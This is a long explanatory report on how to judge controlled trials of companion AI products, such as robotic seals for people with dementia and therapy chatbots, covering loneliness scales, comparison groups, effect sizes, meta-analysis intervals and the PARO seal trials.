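# What controlled trials show about companion AI for isolated and vulnerable people

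## What companion AI is and what trials measure

Companion AI means robots and programs that offer company, comfort or emotional support through repeated interaction. Examples include a furry robotic seal for people with dementia and a phone app that chats with users at any hour. Companies and care services offer these products to people who are lonely, live alone, have dementia or are in psychological distress. WHO's *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025) estimates that one in six people worldwide is lonely and that up to one in three older adults is socially isolated.

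A care home manager considering two robotic seals wants to know whether they will calm agitated residents, and perhaps whether a few more hours of an activities worker would do the same. A health service considering a chatbot for people waiting for therapy wants to know whether their depression will lift sooner if they use it. Trials can help answer both questions, but a trial of one product is weak evidence about a different one, and a product that helps with one problem may not help with others. It helps to know which product a trial tested and which outcomes it measured before looking at its results.

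### Five kinds of product

Robotic pets respond to touch and sound with movement and animal noises. Paro, a baby seal with soft fur, and AIBO, Sony's robot dog, appear often in research on older people. Using one takes no conversation and very little memory, which is much of the appeal for people with advanced dementia.

Talking robots hold conversations or appear to. Pepper is a humanoid about the height of a child, and BOCCO emo is a small Japanese tabletop robot. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) tested a BOCCO emo service with older people living alone in and around Tokyo. The person spoke a message, a trained human operator wrote a sympathetic reply, and the robot read it aloud. Operators worked in shifts to cover day and night. Only the quizzes, reminders and daily greetings ran automatically, and relatives could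 also send messages from a phone. The trial tested the robot and its operators together, so its results don't show how well the same robot would work with a language model writing the replies.

Voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa answer spoken questions, play music and set reminders. Their makers built them for convenience, but they count as companion AI when someone offers them for company. Newer versions run on large language models and can hold conversations that older ones could not, so a trial's date matters when interpreting its results.

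Therapy chatbots aim to relieve depression or anxiety, usually with exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment that aims to change habits of thought and behaviour. A scripted chatbot, such as Woebot, picks its replies from text that people wrote in advance, so a clinician can read every sentence before a patient does. A generative chatbot, such as Dartmouth College's Therabot, uses a large language model to compose each reply. It can respond to almost anything the user brings up, but nobody can check all its replies beforehand.

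Companion chatbots, such as Replika and the characters on Character.AI, are offered for friendship, romance or role play, not as treatments. Many people also use general-purpose assistants like ChatGPT this way.

Reviews do not always separate these products. *Efficacy of Technology-Based Interventions on the Reduction of Loneliness* (Meier, 2026), for instance, groups web-based programmes, mobile apps, videoconferencing and socially assistive robots together. An average across that mixture may describe none of them well. Some reviews also include telepresence robots, which are roughly video-call screens on wheels. These fall outside companion AI as defined here, because the company comes from the relative on the screen.

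### Loneliness and social isolation

Loneliness is the gap a person feels between the relationships they have and those they want. Social isolation is having few contacts with other people, whatever the person feels about it. A widower who eats every meal with other residents of his care home may still be lonely because he misses his wife. A retired farmer who sees one neighbour a fortnight and likes it that way is isolated but not lonely.

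*Research on the measurement of loneliness* (Alma Economics, 2025), a report for the British government, separates emotional loneliness, the lack of a close attachment such as a partner or best friend, from social loneliness, the lack of a wider circle. A weekly lunch club might ease social loneliness without helping the widower, whose loneliness is emotional.

Researchers studying both loneliness and isolation have to measure them separately. Reed, Chen and colleagues (2025) did so in a trial of hearing aids, *Hearing Intervention, Social Isolation, and Loneliness*. To measure isolation, they asked participants about twelve social roles (spouse, child, neighbour and so on) and counted the people in each role they had contact with at least once every two weeks, up to seven per role. To measure loneliness, they used a questionnaire about feelings. A robot doesn't count as a contact on the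 isolation measure, so it could reduce isolation only indirectly, for example by prompting a call to a daughter or giving residents something to gather round. A seller who promises less isolation should therefore have evidence from a measure of contacts.

### The questionnaires

Nearly all the outcomes in this field come from questionnaires. *Measuring loneliness* (Gosling, Colle and colleagues, 2024) describes the first four in the table. The ranges for the two dementia scales come from *Healthcare resource utilisation and costs of agitation in people with dementia*, a study of English care homes. On all six, a higher score is worse.

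| Scale | What it measures | Who fills it in | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA Loneliness Scale, 20 items | Loneliness | The person | 20 to 80 |
| UCLA short form, 3 items | Loneliness | The person | Usually 3 to 9 |
| Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9) | Symptoms of depression over two weeks | The person | 0 to 27 |
| Generalised Anxiety Disorder scale (GAD-7) | Symptoms of anxiety over two weeks | The person | 0 to 21 |
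| Cohen-Mansfield Agitation Inventory | How often each of 29 agitated behaviours occurs | A carer | 29 to 203 |
| Neuropsychiatric Inventory | Frequency times severity of symptoms in 12 areas, agitation among them | A carer | 0 to 12 per area, 0 to 144 in all |

The University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) scale is the most common measure in loneliness research. Alma Economics found it in 21 of 50 studies that tracked change in loneliness. The De Jong Gierveld scale, a set of 11 or 6 statements popular in research on ageing, came second with 12. Researchers often class anyone who scores above 43 on the UCLA scale as lonely; the 977 Americans in their seventies and early eighties whom Reed and colleagues recruited averaged about 33 at the start. People who score high one year mostly score high the next. Daniel Russell's *UCLA Loneliness Scale (Version 3)* (1996) gives a correlation of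 .73 between two measurements a year apart.

Raw scores from the short forms cannot be compared directly when studies use different versions or scoring methods. The three-item form normally offers three answers per question and runs from 3 to 9, but Murayama and Takase used a version that runs from 3 to 12 and admitted people who scored 6 or more. A score of 6 is the midpoint of the usual range but a third of the way up theirs. *The Impact of Interaction Time and Verbal Engagement with Personal Voice Assistants*, a study of older adults, used eight questions with five possible answers each, then divided the total by 20, the number of questions in the full scale.

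Loneliness scales are less reliable when researchers use a cut-off to classify people as lonely. Gosling and colleagues gave both the 20-item and the 3-item form to 1,742 French midwifery students, and scores on the two forms correlated reasonably well. But when the team classified everyone above a cut-off as lonely, the two forms gave conflicting results about who was lonely, and the share of lonely students varied widely with the cut-off. A claim that some percentage of users "stopped being lonely" therefore deserves more suspicion than a change in the average score.

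The scales may also miss small improvements. Experts whom Alma Economics interviewed pointed out that many of the scales were first designed to survey whole populations. Going from "often" to "sometimes" lonely can be a large change in someone's life, but it shifts the score by only one step. Answering all 20 items tires some older people, and abstract questions about companionship are hard for anyone with a cognitive impairment. An unchanged score can therefore mean that the product failed or that the questionnaire missed the change. Scores can also overstate improvement, because participants sometimes give the answers they think will please the people running the programme.

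### How much change a person notices

There are decent estimates of how much a depression or anxiety score must change before a person feels any different. *Effective dose 50 method as the minimal clinically important difference* (Bauer-Staeb, Kounali and colleagues, 2021) used data on 1,122 patients from two depression trials. At several visits, the patients filled in questionnaires and reported whether they felt better, the same or worse than last time. On average, a score had to fall by 3.7 points on the PHQ-9 (depression) or 3.3 points on the GAD-7 (anxiety) for a patient to be as likely as not to report feeling better.

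Those averages combine thresholds that rise steeply with the starting score. A patient who started at 10 on the PHQ-9 needed to drop about 3 points, and one who started at 20 needed about 8. *How much change is enough?* (Kounali, Button and colleagues, 2022) followed 400 patients of British family doctors and found lower thresholds for people with moderate symptoms, 1.7 points on the PHQ-9 and 1.5 on the GAD-7. The two studies' thresholds are similar as a proportion of the starting score, between a fifth and just over a quarter. Neither method works well for people with mild symptoms, whose scores have little room to fall, and Kounali and colleagues warn that people with few symptoms are unlikely to notice a benefit that sicker patients would. Both problems apply to chatbot trials that recruit volunteers with mild symptoms.

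Both estimates concern change within one person, but a trial usually gives an average difference between groups. An average difference of 2 points could mean that every user gained 2 points, or that a third of them gained 6 and the rest gained nothing.

Loneliness has no such benchmark. Kahlon, Aksan and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Layperson-Delivered, Empathy-Focused Program of Telephone Calls on Loneliness*, knew of no established threshold for either the UCLA or the De Jong Gierveld scale. Researchers therefore set their own. In planning a Paris study, *Telepresence Robot Intervention to Reduce Loneliness and Social Isolation in Older Adults* treated a 15 per cent fall on the UCLA scale as clinically relevant, which is a little under 5 points from the assumed starting average. *Predictors and moderators of outcome of ICBT for loneliness*, on an internet therapy programme, required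 a fall of about 2.7 to 2.9 points on a nine-item form scored from 9 to 36. A change of that size exceeds the questionnaire's measurement error, but people may not feel any less lonely.

Work on thresholds for clinically meaningful change in dementia-related agitation is recent. In *Defining a clinically meaningful within-patient change threshold for the Cohen-Mansfield Agitation Inventory*, Meunier, Creel and colleagues (2024), a team that included drug-company staff, set out to derive a threshold from three 12-week trials of the drug brexpiprazole. Liu, Ivenso and colleagues (2025) addressed the same problem in *Three approaches to determining clinically meaningful benefit on the Cohen‐Mansfield Agitation Inventory*. A threshold derived from patients agitated enough for a drug trial may not suit fairly calm care-home residents. The familiar cut-offs, above 45 on the Cohen-Mansfield inventory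 or at least 4 in one area of the Neuropsychiatric Inventory, indicate how severe symptoms are at one moment, not how much improvement is meaningful.

Carers make the ratings on both dementia scales. There is often no alternative, but a care worker can see which resident has the seal, and one who is fond of it may remember fewer outbursts. The rater also changes with the setting, and a daughter at home sees different hours of the day from a nurse on shift. *Care partner evaluation of the behaviors in the Cohen-Mansfield Agitation Inventory* (Oberdhan, Palsgrove and colleagues, 2024) reports that the inventory's original users were professional carers in institutions, while families provide most dementia care.

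### Who gets the product, and who decides

The simplest study design is to measure people before they get the product and again afterwards. The voice-assistant study did this on days 1 and 28. But loneliness also changes for other reasons. A bereavement, a new neighbour or a spell of illness can hide a product's effect or imitate one. People also tend to sign up when things are at their worst, and many would have returned towards their usual state without help.

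A randomised controlled trial deals with this by assigning people by chance to the product or to a comparison group. Murayama and Takase had a computer generate the sequence for their 73 participants. Because assignment doesn't depend on who is outgoing, recently widowed or keen on gadgets, the groups should start out alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure. Events during the trial, such as bereavements or the arrival of new neighbours, should also be spread across both groups. If the groups differ at the end by more than chance would explain, and few people have dropped out, being assigned the product is the likely cause.

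That conclusion is strong but narrow. It applies only to people like the participants, over the weeks the trial lasted, and in comparison with whatever the other group received, which might be nothing. It does not show which individuals benefited, or how much of the effect came from the robot's conversation rather than the attention of the technician who installed it. In a small trial, one group may also be lonelier at the start by chance.

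Assigning individuals makes little sense when they share a living room. Put a robotic seal in a care home and residents in the comparison group will stroke it too, and staff may change how they treat everyone. A cluster trial therefore assigns whole homes by chance. (Reed and colleagues did this on the smallest possible scale, by assigning couples as a unit.) The price is statistical. Residents of one home resemble each other, since they share staff, food and routines, so each extra resident adds less information than a stranger would. To allow for this, statisticians divide the number of participants by

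1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of people per home and ρ, the intracluster correlation, is the share of all the variation in scores that lies between homes. Take ten homes with 20 residents each and a ρ of 0.05. The divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, and the 200 residents carry about as much information as 103 people assigned one by one. An analysis that skips this step makes the result look more certain than it is. The number of homes matters more than the number of residents: with one home in each group, no amount of arithmetic can separate the seal from a good manager.

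Sometimes researchers cannot assign people at random, because a council has already given robots to everyone who asked or a care home refuses random assignment. They can instead run a quasi-experiment, which compares people who were treated with people who were not. *Building Digital Literacy in Older Adults of Low Socioeconomic Status in Singapore* reports an example from a related field, a non-randomised controlled trial of digital training. Such studies can follow ordinary users for longer than most trials do, and they may be the only way to learn about a programme that is already running. But people who want a robot differ from people who do not, and while researchers can adjust for age, health and initial loneliness, they can hardly adjust for curiosity or family encouragement.

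The bias probably makes the product look more effective than it is. *A Meta-Analysis of Interventions to Reduce Loneliness* (Masi, Chen and colleagues, 2011) pooled studies of many kinds of loneliness programme and found larger average effects in before-and-after and non-randomised studies than in randomised ones. The programmes and participants may also have differed between these types of study, so bias may not explain the whole gap. Still, a buyer who has only a quasi-experiment to go on has reason to expect a smaller benefit than advertised.

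## How to judge whether a trial shows an effect

Randomisation makes two groups alike at the start. The trial then measures how they come to differ, which depends as much on what the comparison group received as on the robot or chatbot. Readers should check what that group received before looking at any result.

### What the comparison group got

| The comparison group got | Explanations this rules out | Explanations it leaves open |
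|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Time passing, natural recovery, answering the same questions twice | Hope, extra attention, disappointment at missing out |
| A place on a waitlist | The same as nothing | Hope, extra attention, putting off change until one's turn comes |
| Usual care | The same, plus whatever ordinary care achieves | Hope, attention beyond ordinary care |
| An activity of equal length | Staff attention, company, a break in the routine | Anything particular to the product, including its novelty |
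| The same robot, switched off | The look and feel of the object as well | Only what the movement and sound add, unless people notice the difference |
| Time with a human | Little about whether either one helps | Shows whether the product does as well as a person |

Waitlists are cheap, and they make recruiting easier because everyone gets the product in the end. They also make a treatment look better than it would against usual care. Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues (2024), in *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression*, analysed 333 trials. The average advantage of therapy was 0.95 standard deviations against a waitlist and 0.63 against usual care. (A standard deviation is, roughly, the typical distance of people's scores from their group's average.) Treated patients improved about equally in both kinds of trial, but patients on waitlists improved by only 0.37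 standard deviations, compared with 0.64 for patients in usual care. All these therapies included some human support, so the gap may be different for a chatbot that people use alone, but a buyer should still expect a smaller benefit than a waitlist trial reports.

That discount is an average over hundreds of trials, and a handful of trials can show the opposite. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* found a larger effect on depression in five trials that compared chatbots with self-help books (−0.53) than in three that compared them with waitlists (−0.19). The two sets of trials probably differed in their participants or their chatbots, since otherwise the result would mean that reading a self-help book is worse than waiting. A single trial that assigns people to the chatbot, the book or the waitlist is a much better way to learn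 how much the comparison group matters.

For a care home manager choosing between robotic seals and a few more hours of an activities worker, the useful comparison is with another activity of equal length. A seal session also brings a staff member, a chance to sit with other residents and a break from the television. If the comparison group gets a singalong with the same staff for the same time, none of these can explain a difference in results. However, a believable alternative may have benefits of its own, as *Considerations of trial design and conduct in behavioral interventions* points out for trials in chronic pain. If singing and the seal relieve loneliness about equally, the trial will find little difference between them even though both work. Adding a third group that gets usual care would show whether both are better than usual care.

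The narrowest test compares the robot seal with the same seal switched off, which has the same fur and weight but doesn't move or make a sound. If residents do just as well holding the switched-off seal, the home could buy a soft toy instead.

Software developers can build something similar. Lutz, Offidani and colleagues (2022), including staff of the health software company Click Therapeutics, reviewed 14 trials of health software in *Appropriate controls for digital therapeutic clinical trials*. About half the trials used a waitlist or usual care as the control. Most of the others used a sham app that looked like a treatment but offered general wellbeing tips or lacked the exercises that were supposed to work.

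An ordinary chatbot can also serve as the comparison. *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities, Revisited* (Birk, Kochhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot trial in which a general-purpose language model reduced symptoms of depression about as much as a chatbot built for mental health. Both did better than filling in questionnaires alone. A service paying extra for the specialised chatbot would want a larger trial to show whether it works better.

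A trial of 60 people could easily miss a real difference between a robot and a volunteer visitor, so finding no significant difference would not show that the two are equally good. To show that the robot is about as good, researchers must decide in advance how much worse it could acceptably be, then recruit enough people to rule out a larger difference.

### Improvement without treatment

The before-and-after figures that sellers often quote, such as a fall of so many points in eight weeks, usually include some improvement that would have happened anyway.

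Suppose the older people in a town average 40 on the UCLA scale, with a standard deviation of 10, and a programme recruits people who score 50. They are one standard deviation lonelier than average. Some of them have been lonely for years, but others are having a bad month and will score lower once it passes. Suppose also that the correlation between two measurements is 0.7, where 1 would mean that everybody kept exactly the same position. The expected second score is

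40 + 0.7 × (50 − 40) = 47

The group's average falls by 3 points, or 0.3 standard deviations, without any treatment. In general, the expected fall is (1 − r) × the group's starting distance from the population average, where r is the retest correlation. With the same r, people recruited two standard deviations above average would fall by 0.6 standard deviations.

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* explains that it occurs whenever two measurements are imperfectly correlated. A correlation of 0.7 is close to that between UCLA scale scores taken a year apart. Scores taken a few weeks apart are probably more strongly correlated, which would make the expected fall smaller.

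One of the trials in Meier's review shows how misleading a before-and-after figure can be. Residents of American nursing homes had video calls over 14 weeks, and their loneliness fell by 2.9 points on a ten-item scale, or about 0.6 standard deviations, which would look impressive on its own. But loneliness also fell by 2.3 points in the homes that carried on as usual.

Regression to the mean can also distort a small randomised trial. In a New Zealand trial of a robotic seal, which Meier's team also included, the 17 people in the seal group happened to start almost 5 points lonelier than the 17 in the comparison group. Twelve weeks later they were 1.7 points less lonely than the comparison group, a swing of 6.4 points. With a retest correlation of 0.7, the starting gap would have shrunk by about 1.4 points even if the seal had no effect. Adjusting for starting scores corrects for this, so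 it is worth checking that the researchers did so.

A related mistake is to treat it as evidence of an effect that the robot group improved significantly and the comparison group did not. One group's improvement can be statistically significant and the other's not, even when the two improved by almost the same amount. The relevant figure is the difference between the groups, with its margin of error.

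Uncontrolled studies don't always produce bigger numbers than controlled ones. Masi and colleagues found in 2011 that they did, but a much larger review, *Are loneliness interventions effective for reducing loneliness?* (2025), did not. Its 118 studies without a comparison group showed an average improvement of 0.38 standard deviations, and its 122 randomised trials showed an average advantage of 0.50. The two sets of studies tested different programmes, so these results don't show that trials can do without a comparison group. The 0.38 improvement is not far above the 0.3 in the invented example, and without a comparison group nobody can tell how much of it the programmes caused.

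### The size of the effect

Trials use different questionnaires, so reviewers convert their results to a common unit, the standardised mean difference:

(average of the product group − average of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

In an invented trial with 40 people in each group, the robot group averages 41 on the UCLA scale after eight weeks and the comparison group averages 44, with a standard deviation of 10. The effect size is (41 − 44) ÷ 10 = −0.3. The minus sign here means less loneliness, which is a benefit. Some reviews, such as *Loneliness as a Public Health Challenge*, report benefits as positive numbers instead. Many reviews use Hedges g, which corrects for small samples by shrinking the figure by about 1 per cent with 80 people and about 4 per cent with 20.

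By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. An effect of −0.3 means that, if scores follow the usual bell curve, the average person in the robot group is less lonely than about 62 per cent of the comparison group. With no effect, the figure would be 50 per cent.

The same difference in points produces a larger effect size when participants' scores vary less. If the same trial had admitted only people with similar scores, the standard deviation might have been 5, and the 3-point difference would have counted as −0.6. Multiplying an effect size by the standard deviation converts it back to points. An effect of 0.3 on the PHQ-9, in a group with a standard deviation of 5, is 1.5 points on a 27-point scale.

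It also helps to compare a trial's effect with what is typical. Birk and colleagues cite average effects on depression and anxiety of 0.26 to 0.28 across 176 trials of mental health apps, and 0.28 to 0.31 across 39 trials of chatbots. They would still welcome a paper that reports a much larger effect if its evidence is equally strong.

### When participants know what they got

In a drug trial, the placebo looks like the real pill, so both groups have the same hopes. In a trial that compares a talking robot with no robot, participants know which group they are in. They also rate their own loneliness and depression, so their hopes can affect the scores.

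When participants know which group they are in, their answers tend to widen the gap between the groups. Someone who has been given a robot hopes it will help and may not want to disappoint the researcher who brought it. Someone who volunteered for a robot and got nothing may feel let down and show it in their questionnaire answers. If the first effect lowers the robot group's average score by a point and the second raises the other group's by a point, a useless robot appears to have a 2-point benefit. With a standard deviation of 10, that is a standardized effect of −0.2, about the size that many real trials report.

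Nobody knows how large this inflation is for companion AI, but trials of other software give some idea. Birk and colleagues describe two online trials in which the comparison group got a selection of popular self-help content from the internet. This group found the content about as credible as the treatment group found the purpose-built programme, and expected about as much from it. They also improved almost as much, with a difference between the groups of less than 0.15. Lutz and colleagues describe a trial that compared a video game for children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder with a word game. The treatment game did better on an objective test of attention but not on ratings of symptoms. Neither result proves that hope caused the improvement, since popular content and word games may also help. But both suggest that much of an apparent benefit can disappear when people in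 the comparison group get something they believe will help them.

Researchers can limit how much people's expectations distort the results. They can offer the comparison group a credible alternative and ask everyone at the start how much they expect to benefit. They can add outcomes that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as the number of sedatives prescribed. Where carers do the rating, as with agitation in dementia, someone who doesn't know which residents had the robot can score video recordings instead. A trial that does none of this may still get the direction of an effect right, but it probably overestimates the size.

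### Confidence intervals and prediction intervals

The invented trial found an effect of −0.3, but another 80 people would have produced a somewhat different result. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.14, so the data are compatible with an average effect anywhere from a fairly large benefit to a slight harm. (Strictly, if researchers repeated the trial many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true average effect.) Because the interval includes zero, the result is not statistically significant. The trial is therefore inconclusive and does not show that the robot is ineffective. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of 0.3, a trial needs about 175 people in each group, and more if it assigns whole care homes rather than individuals.

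Pooling trials narrows the confidence interval but raises a new problem, because the trials may have different true effects. Meier's review of technology for loneliness is a good case to work through. It combined 7 randomised trials with 580 participants:

- an online self-help programme for distressed adults in Switzerland
- an online self-care programme for American high school students
- a therapy chatbot for young adults in Poland
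- group therapy over Zoom for older people in Israel
- video calls for nursing home residents in the United States
- an online support group for chronically ill women in the rural United States
- the robotic seal in New Zealand

Only the chatbot and the seal count as companion AI. The search ended in August 2024, so the review includes no trials published after that.

The average effect was −0.21, with a confidence interval from −0.59 to 0.17, so these technologies may have reduced loneliness moderately, had no effect, or made it slightly worse. This average combines seven technologies, so it may not predict the effect of the one a care home buys. The prediction interval, which is the range in which the true effect in a new, similar setting should fall, ran from −1.14 to 0.63. That range extends from a drop in loneliness of more than one standard deviation to a rise of more than half a standard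 deviation.

The prediction interval is wider because it contains two kinds of uncertainty. One is about the average. The other is the real variation between settings, which statisticians write as τ² (tau-squared) and which was about 0.08 here. The textbook formula adds the two:

−0.21 ± 2.57 × √(0.08 + 0.024) = −0.21 ± 0.83

The 0.024 is the squared standard error of the average, and 2.57 is the multiplier for seven trials. This gives an interval of −1.04 to 0.62. The published interval is slightly wider because Meier's team used a bootstrap method, which uses repeated simulation to allow for how roughly seven trials estimate τ². Many reviews also report I², the share of the variation in results that reflects real differences between trials rather than chance. Here it was 57 per cent.

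One reason to be wary of these numbers is that the review gives the American high school programme an effect of exactly zero, even though its own table shows that loneliness fell by 8.5 points among students who took the programme and by 1.0 among those who waited. Dividing that difference by the starting standard deviation gives an effect of about −0.7. A rough recalculation using that figure instead of zero puts the average near −0.3, with a confidence interval that still just includes zero. The evidence still seems inconclusive, but −0.21 is not reliable enough to quote as a precise estimate.

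The two intervals can also support different conclusions. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) pooled 29 trials and found an average effect on depression of −0.55. The confidence interval, −0.70 to −0.40, is well below zero, so on average the chatbots reduced depression more than the comparison conditions did. The prediction interval, −1.23 to 0.13, includes zero. Most of that range indicates a benefit, but a service that adopts such a chatbot could still see no improvement.

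Sometimes a prediction interval shows that the trials should not have been pooled. *Nurse-led pathways for loneliness and social isolation in older adults* calculates a prediction interval of roughly −6.89 to 4.67 standard deviations for a review whose average of −1.11 was statistically significant. No loneliness programme changes people by five or six standard deviations in either direction, and the average of such different results has little practical meaning.

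### Bias ratings, certainty and missing trials

Reviewers usually rate each trial's risk of bias with a checklist from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. The current version covers five things: how the researchers randomised people, whether people got what the plan intended, how much outcome data is missing, how the researchers measured the outcome, and whether they reported only the results they liked. A trial's overall rating is based on the worst of the five. In Meier's review, two trials were at low risk, three raised some concerns and two were at high risk. Of the two at high risk, one was rated that way because many more people had dropped out of one group than the other, and one because the person collecting the answers knew who had had the video calls.

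A low risk-of-bias rating doesn't make up for a weak comparison group. Both of the trials rated low-risk compared their programme with a waitlist and relied on participants to rate their own loneliness. The rating means that the researchers carried out the trial carefully, but participants' hopes of feeling less lonely could still have influenced the result.

GRADE is a system for rating the certainty of a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high, and reviewers mark them down for risk of bias, inconsistent results, imprecise results, evidence that only indirectly fits the question, and signs of unpublished trials. Meier's team took off one level each for bias, inconsistency and imprecision, which brought the rating down to very low. Gong and colleagues rated the chatbot evidence low or very low, and the evidence in the review of 280 loneliness studies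 was also rated low or very low. Very low certainty means that the true effect could be quite different from the estimate, in either direction, so such a review can't be cited as proof that a product works or that it fails.

Publication bias arises because small trials with disappointing results often go unpublished. The small trials that are published then look unusually successful, a pattern the Egger test is designed to detect. The test was clearly positive in Meier's review, where the seal and the Zoom groups had by far the largest effects and also the widest margins of error. Trim-and-fill, a method that estimates how many trials are missing, found none. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* reports the same disagreement between the two methods. With seven trials, neither method is very reliable, and Gong and colleagues ran the Egger test only where they had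 at least ten.

Results can also go missing after publication. Meier's team left out trials whose reports lacked the necessary statistics and did not ask the researchers for them. With enough trials, reviewers can estimate how much publication bias inflates an average effect. When Cuijpers and colleagues adjusted for it, the average effect of psychotherapy on depression fell from 0.77 to 0.43. For a single trial, the best protection is to compare the published report with the trial's public registration. If the researchers registered loneliness as their main outcome but the abstract reports only mood, the result for loneliness was probably disappointing.

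## Whether pet robots help people with dementia

Researchers have tested PARO, a furry robotic seal, more often than any other pet robot in people with dementia. Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology modeled it on animal therapy, for places where a live animal would be impractical. ANZCTR's *Effect of an interactive therapeutic robotic animal on engagement, mood states, agitation* (2014), the public registration of an Australian trial, describes a seal about the size of a newborn baby, with sensors for touch, sound, light and temperature. Software uses the sensor readings to choose a response. When someone strokes the seal, it moves its tail and flippers and opens its eyes. It learns its name and the words its owner uses often, and it cries if it doesn't get enough attention. It is active by day and sleeps at night.

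In some care homes, staff hand the seal to a resident and leave. Others run facilitated sessions, in which a trained member of staff brings a few residents together and passes the seal around. *Long-term care residents and staff perspectives on PARO*, a recent study, describes sessions of about 40 minutes in which each resident had the seal for 5 to 10 minutes while the others watched. Residents could hug it, stroke it, talk to it or keep their distance. A member of staff stayed in the room, and anyone who seemed uncomfortable could stop at once. A trial that compares such a session with usual care cannot separate the effect of the robot from the effect of the company and attention that come with it.

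### The seal against the same seal switched off

The largest trial removed the staff member from the session and added a switched-off seal as a comparison. Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia*, recruited 415 residents with dementia from 28 care homes in Queensland and randomly assigned each home to one of three groups. Nine homes (138 residents) got the working seal, ten (140 residents) got the same seal with its robotic features disabled, and nine (137 residents) continued with usual care. Three afternoons a week for ten weeks, a research assistant handed over the seal with a short scripted introduction, let the resident use it as they liked, and collected it 15 minutes later. Residents in the working-seal group averaged about 26 of the 30 planned sessions.

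The team measured agitation in two ways. On some days, assistants filmed each resident for 15 minutes before the session and 15 minutes during it, and coders timed how long the person looked at the seal, talked, smiled or seemed agitated. Care staff also filled in a 14-item short form of the Cohen-Mansfield inventory, which is scored from 14 to 70 and covers the previous two weeks. The videos show whether residents were calmer while they had the seal, but a manager who hopes for quieter evenings needs the questionnaire results, which show whether residents were calmer in general.

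| Outcome over the ten weeks | Working seal against switched-off seal | Working seal against usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal (video) | More, effect size 0.61 | Not compared |
| Talking (video) | More, 0.29 | Not compared |
| Pleasure (video) | No clear difference (p = 0.10) | More, 0.20 |
| Agitation (video) | No clear difference (p = 0.39) | Less, 0.12 |
| Agitation (staff questionnaire) | No clear difference (p = 0.68) | No clear difference (p = 0.34) |

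Residents looked at the working seal, which moved and made sounds, much more than at the switched-off one. They also talked somewhat more when given the working seal, but there was no clear sign that it made them happier or calmer than the switched-off one did.

The video result for agitation does not establish that the working seal calmed residents more than the switched-off one. The direct comparison gave a difference of 1.3, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 4.2, so the working seal may be slightly more calming or slightly less. Only the working seal did significantly better than usual care, but that comparison is harder to interpret because nobody came in halfway through filming to hand the usual-care residents anything.

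The coders could see whether a resident had a robot seal. Each coder worked with only one of the three groups, which kept them from comparing groups but also meant that different people scored different groups. Agreement between coders was very high, so the use of different coders probably had little effect on the results.

The questionnaire result is weaker than the size of the trial suggests. Many staff left the forms blank or incomplete, and Moyle and colleagues give average changes for only 209 of the 415 residents. That is about 7.5 residents per home, and the intracluster correlation was 0.068. The formula for cluster trials divides the sample size by 1 + 6.5 × 0.068, or about 1.44, so those 209 people provide roughly as much information as 145 people assigned individually. The team filled gaps by carrying earlier scores forward, which may have hidden a real change. The trial therefore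 doesn't rule out a lasting effect on agitation, but it gives a buyer no good reason to expect one. This result deserves more weight than the video result for agitation because the questionnaire is the agitation measure that the team registered as a main outcome.

Residents with the working seal also showed more anger than those in usual care in weeks 1 and 5. In the videos, the anger came from a small group and was not aimed at the seal. Some residents disliked having an activity interrupted, some minded other people handling the seal, and some were upset when the assistant took it away. Five weeks after the sessions ended, the team found no lasting benefit.

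### What the seal costs

A robot seal cost $8,500 when the results came out, according to Aged Care Guide's *New research shows that robotic animals could be the way to go*. If a home has 15 residents who might use it, about the average number per home in the Queensland trial, the seal costs around $570 per resident.

*The cost effectiveness of using PARO a therapeutic robotic seal* (2018), an economic analysis of the same trial, gives a much smaller figure. Compared with usual care, the working seal cost $50.47 more per resident over the trial, and the switched-off seal cost $37.26 more. For 138 residents, the working seal comes to about $7,000, which is less than the price of one robot, so the analysis presumably spread the purchase over a longer working life. A home that stops using its seal after one season will pay far more per resident.

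The analysis also estimates that each point of agitation avoided on the staff questionnaire cost $13.01 with the working seal and $12.85 with the switched-off one. Dividing the extra costs by these figures gives improvements of about 3.9 and 2.9 points, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. For the working seal at week 10, the trial's confidence interval ran from an improvement of 8.3 points to a worsening of 0.5. If the true effect is zero, the home has paid $50 per resident without reducing agitation. The analysis nevertheless rates both versions as cost-effective because the estimated cost per point is much higher for group activities and sensory programmes, but that conclusion depends on the improvement being real.

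Haltaufderheide, Lucht and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing efficiency and well-being*, overstate the case against the robots. Their review of 39 articles on socially assistive devices concludes that they can do better than standard care but are "far less effective than plush toys or placebo devices". The Queensland figures don't support "far less", since the two seals cost almost the same per point and the working one held residents' attention better. Moyle and colleagues conclude more modestly that a home short of money can use a soft toy. They also advise against using the seal to replace staff time and suggest using it when staff are busy elsewhere.

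### Group sessions in Norway

A Norwegian trial tested facilitated group sessions with Paro, the robot seal. It assigned ten nursing home units, with 60 residents in all, to these sessions or usual care. Local nurses trained for the purpose led groups of five or six residents in 30-minute sessions twice a week for 12 weeks (Jøranson, Pedersen and colleagues, 2016, *Group activity with Paro in nursing homes*).

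The two groups did not differ significantly on agitation or depression when the sessions ended, but they differed on both three months later. *Artificial intelligence for older people receiving long-term care*, a systematic review, reports that by week 12, scores on a depression scale for people with dementia had fallen by 1.1 points in the seal group and risen by 1.2 in the comparison group. By week 25, the fall was 1.8 points and the rise 2.4. The difference in agitation at week 25 was 5.5 points, with a confidence interval that only just excluded zero (0.1 to 11.0).

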